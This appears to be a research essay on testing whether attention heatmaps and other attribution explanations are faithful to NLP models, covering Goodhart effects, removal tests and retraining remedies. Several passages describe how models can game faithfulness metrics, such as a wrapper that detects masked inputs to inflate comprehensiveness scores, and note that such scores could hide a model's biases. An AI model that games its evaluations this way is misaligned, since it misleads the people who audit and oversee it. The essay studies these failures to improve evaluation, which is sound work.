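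Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a score into a range where its old relationship to what it measures no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed well up to the limit it was built for but give wrong readings in stronger winds. The original translation model passed the equal-weights test for 48% of function words, and the trained one for 98%. Even if passing was related to faithfulness in ordinary models, nobody had observed that relationship at 98%.

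Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the system instead of only selecting among existing options. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and puts up so many that they slow the wind. This is the most relevant variant here because training on a test changes the parameters of the model being tested.

Training can raise a test score without making attention more faithful in several ways. One is metric manipulation, which changes the score directly and nothing else, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anything. Training would do the same if it changed only how a model responds to altered weights, and not how it reaches its ordinary outputs. Another is intervening on a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and students' marks on two different tests rise but agree less well than before. All three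 tests that alter attention weights depend on how strongly the output reacts to the alteration. Training that reaction can raise all three scores together, so a gain on a weight test left out of the loss is less independent than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant add that optimizing a metric does not necessarily make the overall outcome worse.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* recalls an earlier objection that this variant is defined in terms of agents while the others are statistical, but largely drops it because Goodhart's law has many facets anyway. The categories also overlap, since an agent can exploit any of the other three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the variant aside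 because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, though it expected that later systems might be able to. A small translation model does not plan to deceive anyone, but the agent could instead be a developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard.

### Three models with the same heatmap

A constructed example shows how a model can pass a faithfulness test without being faithful. Three models process the same three words and give them attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their heatmaps are identical. All three also give the label "positive" a probability of 0.90.

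Model A works as the heatmap suggests. The three words supply evidence of 4, −1.5 and −3, where positive numbers favor the positive label. The model multiplies each by its weight and adds the results: 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.2. The last layer turns 2.2 into a probability of 0.90.

Model B takes its answer from the third word, through a path that bypasses the weighted average. Altering the attention weights makes it output 0.10. A network could do this because it calculates the weights from the hidden states. If the last layer also receives information about those states by another path, it can learn to predict the average and lower its confidence when the average it receives differs. The translation model's predictions from the preceding English showed that bypasses exist in practice. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to be less faithful because they are better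 at such predictions.

Model C does the same sum as model A, with the same numbers, but its encoder has filled the vector at the first position with content from the third word. The weight of 0.7 does determine the output, but a reader of the heatmap would credit the first word instead of the third.

The table shows each model's output after various changes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attention weights stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when a word changes, and reversing a word's evidence means flipping its sign.

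| Change | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Largest weight set to zero | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All weights equal | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| First word's evidence reversed | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Third word's evidence reversed | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Vector at the first position reversed | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

All three models pass both weight tests, since the label changes to negative each time. Model B passes by the widest margin. (The 0.35 comes from zeroing the weight without rescaling the others. With rescaling it would be 0.12, still above model B's 0.10.)

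Model B would also rank first on the translation team's loss, where lower is better. Shuffling the weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives model A an output of 0.37. With its three probabilities in the formula, model A's loss is −0.94, while model B's is −2.30. Model A could lower its loss and still work as its heatmap suggests, for example if the negative evidence from its second and third words became stronger. It could also lower its loss by becoming more like model B.

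Changing the words distinguishes model A from models B and C. When the first word's evidence goes from 4 to −4, model A's sum falls to −3.4 and its output to 0.03. Models B and C stay at 0.90, although their heatmaps give that word most of the weight. Reversing the third word's evidence barely changes model A's output, but it changes the label in both of the others. Telling model B from model C requires changing the vector at the first position everywhere the model uses it, which reverses model C's output and leaves model B's unchanged.

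Even model A's heatmap is an incomplete explanation. Its second and third words each contribute −0.3 to the sum, although one has twice the weight of the other.

The harm done by training would depend on the starting model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. If training turned a model that already ignored its attention weights into model B, the heatmap would be no worse, and the only loss would be that the test no longer revealed the problem. If training turned model A into model B, it would destroy a faithful explanation while raising the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between goal and measure. Long-tailed gaps, where extreme cases are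 relatively common, favor the harmful version. Model B is an extreme case, with a perfect score and a useless heatmap. It is unknown how often training produces such models, so the theorem does not settle which version applies to attention.

### Training changes the model too

The best reply to the Goodhart argument is that training changes the model as well as its score. Engineers who strengthen a bridge until it passes a load test end up with a stronger bridge, even though passing the test was their target. Faithfulness is a relation between a heatmap and a model, so researchers can achieve it by changing the model until the heatmap fits. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* makes the related point that written explanations have no fixed correct answer to train towards, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's own decisions and on how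 they change under intervention. If training produces a model that really routes its decisions through attention, the researchers have what they wanted.

The translation results give this reply some support. Scores rose most for function words, where the bypass through the English context had been strongest. The model's ordinary translations also changed, with a small but statistically significant gain in BLEU (p < 0.01). For a German phrase meaning only "in the north", the original model wrote "from north america" and the fine-tuned model wrote "from north". Training that only taught the model to react to altered weights, as model B does, would not have changed these translations.

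The comparison with the bridge is imperfect, though, because a load test applies the kind of weight a bridge will carry in use, whereas nobody alters a model's attention weights in normal use. A model can therefore learn to respond to the test in a way that plays no part in its everyday work. Better translations suggest that the model makes more use of the German sentence, but they do not show that it uses the words with the largest weights.

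Recent work on written reasoning gives evidence for both sides. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, had three language models produce several chains of thought for each question and scored each chain on one faithfulness test. They then trained each model towards its highest-scoring chains and measured how its scores on other tests changed. Four of the tests change the text of the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these four improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions, compared with about 36 expected by chance in each set.

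Training on these four tests also raised scores in 40 of 48 cases on a very different test, in which researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and see whether its answer changes. That improvement is hard to explain if the models had only learned tricks for particular alterations of the text.

In the paraphrasing test, unlike in the other three, the answer should stay the same because the meaning has not changed. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to be sensitive to changes can make it worse at ignoring harmless ones. Model B is an extreme case, since it reacts to every alteration, whether or not it should. These results concern chains of thought, and Sun and colleagues stress that all of their tests are proxies, with no gold standard to check them against.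 Even so, the evidence suggests that a faithfulness loss should penalize unnecessary reactions as well as reward necessary ones.

### Dependence on the weights and explanation by them

Model B also has a philosophical defense. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a common view is that explanation fundamentally involves asymmetric dependence, mainly causal dependence. Interventions are the usual way to find such dependence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies this idea to neural networks by treating the network's graph of calculations as a causal graph. An intervention sets one internal quantity to a new value and cuts its connection to whatever normally determines it. Setting the largest attention weight to zero fits this definition, and it lowers model B's output from 0.90 to 0.10. On this view, model B's output depends on its attention weights, so the weights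 seem to be part of the explanation.

Model B's output depends on its attention weights, but this dependence is not specific to any word. The model outputs 0.10 whether someone moves the largest weight to the second word, moves it to the third or makes all the weights equal. The weights explain why the output is 0.90 instead of 0.10 in roughly the way that an intact fuse explains why a radio is playing, but not why it is playing a particular song. People read a heatmap to find out which words led to the label, and model B's weights contain no information about that.

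The difference is easy to write down for model A. If $z$ is the sum that the last layer converts to a probability and $e_i$ is the evidence from word $i$, then

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ equals the change in the sum per unit change in word $i$'s evidence. In model C, this is true of the vector at each position but not of the word displayed there. In model B, changing the first word's evidence has no effect, although its weight is 0.7. Weight tests show that the output changes with $\alpha$, but a heatmap over words explains the output faithfully only if it also matches how the output changes with the words. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) similarly equates the search for an explanation with asking which changes to the input would change the output or leave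 it the same.

Altering the weights selectively can still reveal something about individual words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interventions as altering a mechanism one part at a time to learn what each part contributes. Making all the weights equal changes every part at once. Zeroing one weight at a time is closer to that ideal, provided that one compares the results. Zeroing the second or third weight in model A leaves the output at 0.92, while zeroing the first lowers it to 0.35. Model B's output drops to 0.10 in every case, which shows that the drop doesn't depend on which weight is zeroed. The usual tests don't make this comparison, because they check only whether the output changes when the largest weight is removed.

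*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports a more radical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all. They say a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, and nobody can change attention while keeping all the other variables the same. This seems too strong as a point about software, since researchers routinely overwrite the attention weights and leave the hidden states alone. But the network itself would never compute those weights from those states, and model B reacts to exactly this mismatch.

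An interchange intervention can reduce the problem. It replaces an internal value with the value that the same network computes for a different input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses this method to check whether a neuron carries a particular piece of information. In the three-word example, one would run the model on a text whose first word has evidence of −4 and copy the resulting vector into the original run. Model A's output would fall to 0.03, and model B's would stay at 0.90. The network does produce the copied vector, although it may still be unusual next to the vectors from the original text.

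### What the published gains can rule out

The translation team's higher pass rates show that the trained model's output now depends on the attention weights for most function words, at least in the sense that model B's does. The trained model changes most of these words under all three alterations, whereas the original model's output could fairly be described as unaffected by the weights for most of them.

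Models A and C would have identical pass rates both before and after training, so the pass rates cannot distinguish them. Every test that alters attention weights starts after the encoder has finished, and from that point the two models do the same arithmetic. Model C is also a realistic worry for this system, because nothing in the faithfulness loss penalizes its recurrent encoder for moving information between positions.

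The pass rates also cannot rule out model B, which would score at least as well as model A. The changed translations and the uneven transfer between tests both count against a pure version of model B. Model B would pass both the equal-weights test and the zeroing test, but the model trained only on equal weights still failed the zeroing test for nearly half of its function words, so it had evidently not learned to react to every alteration. It could still have learned to react to unusually even weights, and the model trained on all three tests could have learned several such narrow reactions. A real network could also combine models A and B, relying on attention for some words and on a bypass for others.

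The gains that Xie and colleagues report come from tests that remove words, which would separate model A from models B and C. Replacing the first word with a blank removes its evidence and lowers model A's output from 0.90 to 0.35, a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Models B and C would stay at 0.90 and score zero. Comprehensiveness would therefore expose both B and C if they had not been trained on it.

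Adding comprehensiveness to the loss rewards a new version of model B that detects missing words and lowers its confidence. Hsia and colleagues built a system that does this while giving its usual predictions and explanations for ordinary text. The rise in comprehensiveness that Xie and colleagues found could come from this behavior, from a heatmap that picks out more influential words, or from a model that now relies more on the words it highlights.

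## Raising the score without changing the explanation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how a model behaves when words are missing from its input. Text with missing words is easy to recognize. A film review without its top-scored words has gaps in its grammar and few words of praise or criticism, and a review reduced to its top-scored words is a string of fragments. Hsia and colleagues built a system that recognizes both kinds of text and adjusts its confidence to score better on the tests. Its scores rise steeply, while its predictions and explanations for ordinary text barely change.

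### How the wrapper works

The system is a wrapper, an extra layer of software around an existing model. Its main component is a second network, the case detector, which decides what kind of text has come in. The wrapper then does one of three things:

- If the text is ordinary, it passes on the original model's output unchanged.
- If the text contains only the explanation for some label, it sets the confidence in that label to 1.
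- If the text is what remains after someone removed the explanation for some label, it sets the confidence in that label to 0.

Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each combination of model and attribution method. They used three copies of every training text: the whole text, the 10% of words with the highest scores, and the text without those words. For a task with two labels, the detector has to distinguish five cases, because whole texts count as one case and each of the two kinds of altered text has a separate case for each label. The detector and the model inside the wrapper were both versions of BERT, a widely used transformer, and the detector needed only three passes through the training data.

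The detector also has to infer which label the model gave to the full text, because the wrapper changes the model's confidence in that label. The remaining words are usually enough to infer it. On Movies, a dataset of film reviews, the original model's confidence in its label still averaged 82% after the words with the most attention were removed.

In the paper's example, a model labels "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive with a confidence of 0.7, and the explanation consists of "like", "acting", "is" and "great". The remaining words, "I this movie. The", get a confidence of 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper detects that these words are a positive review with its explanation removed and lowers their confidence to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. It also detects when the input is only the explanation and raises that confidence from 0.8 to 1.

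A heatmap of attention weights comes from the same run as the prediction, so it does not change as long as the detector classifies ordinary text as ordinary. LIME works by running altered copies of the text, so its explanation is certain to stay the same only if someone computes it on the model inside the wrapper.

### The highest possible score

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, as it is for comprehensiveness. Other researchers still use the original sign, including Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. With $p$, $x$ and $r$ as before, the two scores are

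$$C = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad S = p(r) - p(x)$$

When we add them, the confidence in the full text cancels:

$$C + S = p(r) - p(x \setminus r) \le 1$$

The sum cannot exceed 1 because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only when the model is certain of its label given the explanation alone and gives that label no probability without the explanation. The wrapper aims for exactly these two values. In the example, it raises the sum from 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. (With the original sign, the same limit applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.)

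The formulas also create a tradeoff between the maximum values of the two scores. Comprehensiveness can be at most $p(x)$ and sufficiency at most $1 - p(x)$, so a model that is 99% confident about the full text cannot score above 0.01 on sufficiency, however good its explanation is.

### The scores with and without the wrapper

The table gives the results for Movies, with the sign of sufficiency reversed. Integrated gradients is a gradient-based attribution method, and the random explanations are words picked without using the model.

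| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: original | Wrapped | Sufficiency: original | Wrapped | Sum: original | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With attention as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, stayed at 92.4. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.05 to 0.59, and the wrapped version of LIME reached a sum of 1.00 after rounding.

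Sufficiency hardly changed on Movies because the model was almost certain about the full reviews, which left no room for a positive score. It should still have risen to about zero, since the wrapper gives explanations a confidence of 1. It probably stayed at −0.09 for attention because the detector made mistakes. If the detector mistakes a positive review's explanation for a negative one's, the confidence in "positive" drops to 0. In a preprint of the paper, Hsia and colleagues report that the detector for attention on Movies was right 93.3% of the time. Across all datasets and methods, detector accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%.

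Mistakes on ordinary text do more damage because they change the system's actual predictions. The detectors recognized 99% of ordinary inputs on average, but F1 fell slightly on two datasets. With attention, it fell from 71.4 to 70.3 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, and with the gradient-based method, it fell from 90.7 to 89.2 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

The most striking case is random explanations, since nobody would expect randomly chosen words to explain a prediction. On MultiRC, they scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, while the best method without it scored 0.31. On Movies, they scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it, but this comparison may rest on an error in the table. The random scores for Movies are identical to those for BoolQ, and they do not fit the paper's own chart of average confidences on Movies, which implies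 an original sufficiency of about −0.35 instead of −0.06. FEVER's scores for attention and gradients also repeat those of another dataset. The finding does not depend on these rows, because the MultiRC results also show it.

### What the experiment proves

For nearly all ordinary text, the wrapped system uses the original model to make its prediction and shows the original heatmap. The heatmap is therefore as faithful as before, but its comprehensiveness score on Movies is almost five times as high, so a high score does not entail a faithful explanation.

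Many other tests probably share this weakness. Shanklin and colleagues express a range of faithfulness measures in a common form that depends on the model only through its scores for the original input and for altered versions of it. Anyone who controls how the model scores altered inputs can therefore raise the result without changing the prediction being explained.

The experiment does not prove that ordinary training with a faithfulness loss would lead to the same behavior. Hsia and colleagues wrote the wrapper's rules by hand and trained the detector on labeled examples of each case. Xie and colleagues' training method provides neither the rules nor the labels, but its comprehensiveness loss would reward a model for learning to recognize missing words, which BERT can evidently learn to do quickly.

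The published scores do not settle whether this happened. Xie and colleagues' comprehensiveness of 0.323 on film reviews is far below the wrapper's 0.89, but that does not rule it out, because their loss stops rewarding a model once its confidence has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. A model whose confidence fell by exactly that factor on every review, by whatever means, would score no more than 0.63. The 2.3-point drop in accuracy does not settle the question either. A perfect detector would leave accuracy unchanged, but an imperfect one can lower it, as happened on MultiRC, and so can a real change in which words the model uses.

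Removing the same number of low-scored words from the trained model's input could show whether it has learned to react to gaps. If it has, it would lose confidence then too. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training attention, or training on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, produces this behavior. The closest recent studies are about images and written explanations.

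### Related experiments on images and written explanations

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers with several kinds of guidance about which part of a picture matters. The pictures showed clothing on photographic backgrounds, with an added shortcut, such as a colored square in the corner that usually matched the correct label. The researchers then tested the models on pictures where the shortcut was random, so a model relying on it would do badly.

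Two of Dembinsky and colleagues' training goals closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they use the outline of the clothing as the important region instead of the model's own explanation. One goal trained the model to classify the clothing with the background removed. It helped most, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The other discouraged confident predictions when the clothing was missing, and it rarely helped, possibly because a model can learn to be unsure about pictures with a hole in the middle and still use the shortcut in complete ones. That would be a mild form of what the wrapper does. They did not test this possibility.

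They also trained models to produce heatmaps that matched the outline of the clothing. The share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, so the models had learned to highlight the clothing more than to rely on it. Neither better heatmaps nor better accuracy reliably came with higher scores on faithfulness tests that alter the input.

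*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* checked whether models gamed its two-sided reward for written explanations. The researchers had noted that a model might keep its explanations short to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, or copy large parts of the prompt to be sure of mentioning the right one. After training, the correlation between the influence of randomly inserted words and their mention in the explanation rose to 0.536 for a Llama model and 0.404 for a Qwen model.

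The researchers found no significant increase in copying, but the explanations became systematically shorter, especially where the models mentioned no influence. They call this a risk-averse strategy, yet conclude that the models avoided simple gaming. That seems too generous, since one of the two suspected behaviors did appear. However, brevity alone could not have produced the higher correlation, because the test set contained equal numbers of influential and uninfluential words, and a model that never mentioned the inserted word would have scored zero.

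This study provides little evidence about the wrapper's trick in any case, because its training signal applied only to the text of the explanation, which the model wrote after its decision was fixed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* also applies its loss only to the explanation. A comprehensiveness loss, by contrast, acts directly on how the model classifies altered text, which is what the wrapper changes.

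### Whether gaming has to be deliberate

Hsia and colleagues set out to inflate the scores. They also cite 2020 work by Pruthi and colleagues, who deliberately trained models to show misleading attention. These demonstrations may still apply to a research team that adds a faithfulness loss, even though the team doesn't intend to manipulate scores or attention.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They studied the insertion test for image classifiers, which starts from a blank picture, adds pixels in order of their importance scores and records how quickly the model's confidence returns. Like sufficiency, the test rewards an explanation that can produce the prediction by itself. They kept the classifier fixed and used gradient descent to find the heatmap with the best insertion score for each picture, without explicitly directing the search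 to exploit flaws in the test.

The resulting heatmaps had the highest insertion scores of all the methods compared, but they were noisy and fragmented. To find out why they scored so well, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal features that supported the prediction for the complete picture. They switched these features off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, until that confidence had fallen by half. Then they repeated the insertion test with the same features switched off. The optimized heatmaps kept about 80% of their score, so the selected pixels were producing the right label largely through other features. Similar optimization could also make the classifier detect the target object in a black picture.

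The optimization therefore found an unintended way to score well because one existed and the score did not penalize it. Unlike training with a faithfulness loss, the experiment changed the heatmap and left the model alone. Training a model's parameters gives gradient descent many more ways to raise a score, but the training also has to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The result makes accidental gaming plausible for attention but doesn't show how common it is.

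### Would inspecting the model expose the trick?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to constructions like the wrapper. They wrote before Hsia and colleagues, and the work they criticized included a 2020 attack on LIME by Slack and colleagues. That attack also trained a classifier to detect altered inputs and sent those inputs to a different model. Because LIME relies on altered inputs, it ended up explaining a model that had no part in the real predictions. Ju and colleagues argue that this does not show LIME to be unreliable, because the attackers had replaced the model that LIME was supposed to explain.

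They add that such attacks work only if people treat the model as a black box, and they see no compelling reason to do so. A neural network is hard to understand because its calculations are complicated, not because anyone has hidden them. Someone who examined the attacked system would find the detector and the second model and know to ignore the result.

Anyone who opened the wrapper would also find a separate detector with a few simple rules, and would see that the comprehensiveness score mostly measures those rules. But outsiders often lack the access to do this. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must by law tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A lender could report an excellent faithfulness score for its explanations, and an applicant couldn't look inside the model to check. Hsia and colleagues mention a similar worst case, in which someone uses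 high scores to hide a model's biases.

Hsia and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on secrecy, although they do not discuss Ju and colleagues' objection. They argue that people who try hard to raise a benchmark's score within the rules should also make useful progress. For example, lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, required real advances in computer vision. On this view, calling the wrapper a cheat does not defend the benchmark, because a benchmark exists to encourage people to optimize it.

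A rule against treating altered text differently would be hard to apply, because every model does this to some extent. The original model's confidence of 0.4 on "I this movie. The" is no more correct than the wrapper's 0, since nobody trained the model on such text or decided what its answer should be.

The objection is weaker still for a model trained with a faithfulness loss. The trained model is the one people will use, so it can't be dismissed as a replacement. The trick would also be much harder to find by inspection. If training had taught a single network to recognize missing words, that ability would be spread over millions of parameters, with no separate detector. The trick would then be opaque for the same reason that Ju and colleagues give for neural networks in general.

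The wrapper works only when altered text is recognizable, a weakness that can be exploited without any inspection. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail for attribution methods whose altered inputs look like ordinary ones. Researchers can also make altered text familiar by training the model on it, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats such training as a condition for a valid faithfulness test.

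## Training the model on masked inputs to make the test fair

Removing words may change the output of a model trained only on complete sentences, even if those words hardly mattered, because the resulting text is unfamiliar to it (out-of-distribution). This problem distorts scores for ordinary models too, not only for a wrapper built to exploit it. Some researchers therefore hold that a removal test is valid only if the model has trained on inputs with missing words. The Goodhart argument seems to conflict with this view, because it warns against training a model on its own test.

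### How unfamiliar text distorts a score

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same randomly chosen words from a text in five ways, such as cutting them out, replacing them with a mask symbol, or setting the numbers that represent them to zero. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower with zeros than with the mask symbol. The missing words were the same, so the difference must come from how each kind of gap affects the model.

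Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a fall in accuracy after removing parts of the input is ambiguous, since either the lost information or the strange input could have caused it. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak because, for a particular trained model, it is clear enough that replacing the words changed the output. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

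Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that labels single words. Replacing the only word with a mask symbol always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol, which the model has never seen. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, both label "dull" negative with a confidence of 0.95. One copy gives the lone mask symbol a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the other gives it 0.20. The measured importance of "dull" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people think they convey.

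### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called remove and retrain (ROAR). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every picture in a dataset. The researchers blank out the top-ranked share in both the training and test pictures, then train a new model on the altered training pictures. If the new model does worse than one trained on pictures with random pixels blanked out, the ranking has identified pixels that matter. The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels.

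They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they removed the 12 useless features first, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, as it should.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five masking levels with three repeats, 120 training runs in total, and left out the large ImageNet dataset for that reason. The results can also be hard to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for three methods, removing the highest-ranked pixels from small images did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Either these methods ranked the wrong pixels highest, or the remaining pixels contained the same information,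 and ROAR cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The same thing happens in text when "great" is masked in a review that also contains "liked". Madsen and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with Recursive ROAR, which masks the 10% of words that the heatmap ranks highest, retrains the model, computes a new heatmap from it, and repeats until every word is masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful heatmap should rank "liked" highest, so "liked" is masked next. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, this method recovered the correct order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not.

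To get a single score, they plot performance against the share of words masked and measure how far the heatmap's curve lies below the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means that the heatmap is no better than random, and 100 means that the first masking step lowers performance to its level with every word masked. The table gives some results for the recurrent model with attention that Jain and Wallace used.

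| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Hospital records (anemia) | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except SST, even though the models weren't trained with a faithfulness loss. Madsen and colleagues concluded that attention can be faithful, contrary to much earlier work, but that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

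Retraining creates a new problem, because the positions of the masked inputs can reveal the label. If a heatmap marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label, the researchers mask it in negative reviews. The retrained model can then infer that any review still containing "bad" is positive. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised a similar concern about the positions of missing pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong and colleagues (2022) showed that the shape of the mask alone can leak enough information about the label to distort scores severely. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), their remedy fills the masked areas with noisy estimates so that a model cannot easily find them.

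Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a heatmap look less faithful than it is, but never more. Other biases, however, can make a heatmap look more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and the version by Rong and colleagues have a persistent bias related to blurriness. Similarly, in the fine-grained explanation study, smoothing one method's heatmaps was enough to make it do as well as two methods that had done slightly better.

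The most basic objection, as Hsia and colleagues point out, is that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say that their test evaluates a type of model, not a particular trained copy. Their test is therefore a poor check on a faithfulness loss. If training has made Xie and colleagues' transformer lose confidence whenever its input has a gap, retraining with the ordinary loss alone would overwrite this behavior instead of revealing it. ROAR could still answer the separate question of whether the highlighted words carry information about the label.

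### Training on random deletions

Hase and colleagues change the model's original training, so the model researchers test is the same one people use. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same correct label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with randomly removed words, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and it then made almost no difference whether the removed words were replaced with mask symbols, zeros or one of the other options.

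They then compared explanation scores for ordinary BERT models and models trained this way. The table shows the results for LIME. Sufficiency keeps its original sign, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | With random deletions | Sufficiency: ordinary | With random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
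| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find some set of words whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. They say it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models for their higher scores. They do consider it safe to search for the best-scoring explanation when the model was trained on random deletions.

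The lower scores may have a second cause. A model that regularly sees reviews without "great" has to learn to use "liked" as well, so its predictions really do depend less on "great". The training may therefore have both corrected the measurement and changed the model, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

The training also only partly matches the comprehensiveness test, which removes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The training copies lose at least half of theirs, so only the 50% removal matches something the model trained on. The sufficiency test keeps the same shares of words as the training copies. Integrated gradients, a weak method on this test, improved on all five datasets, and the model's practice at reading fragments probably helped.

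### Masked fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. They test this with RoBERTa, a model based on BERT, on 16 classification datasets.

Training on masked text did not lower average performance on complete texts, although it took more passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial datasets. The clearest sign of improvement came from texts in which every word was masked. Only the length of the text is available there, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always picking the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but reached that level after training on masked text.

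Masking words according to a heatmap is not random, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also checked whether the resulting texts were typical inputs for the model. They used a statistical test for unusual inputs to compare the model's internal values for these texts with its values for randomly masked ones. Only the model with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. They acknowledge that passing cannot prove that the inputs are typical, but most earlier work had not checked at all.

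Masked fine-tuning let them run Recursive ROAR without retraining. On SST, gradients scored 40.4, compared with 26.1 for the retrained RoBERTa models in the 2021 study, and integrated gradients scored 45.3, compared with 32.9. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ and retraining leaks the label. They did not measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because they consider the test invalid there, so their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful rests partly on theory. None of the nine attribution methods they tested used attention weights.

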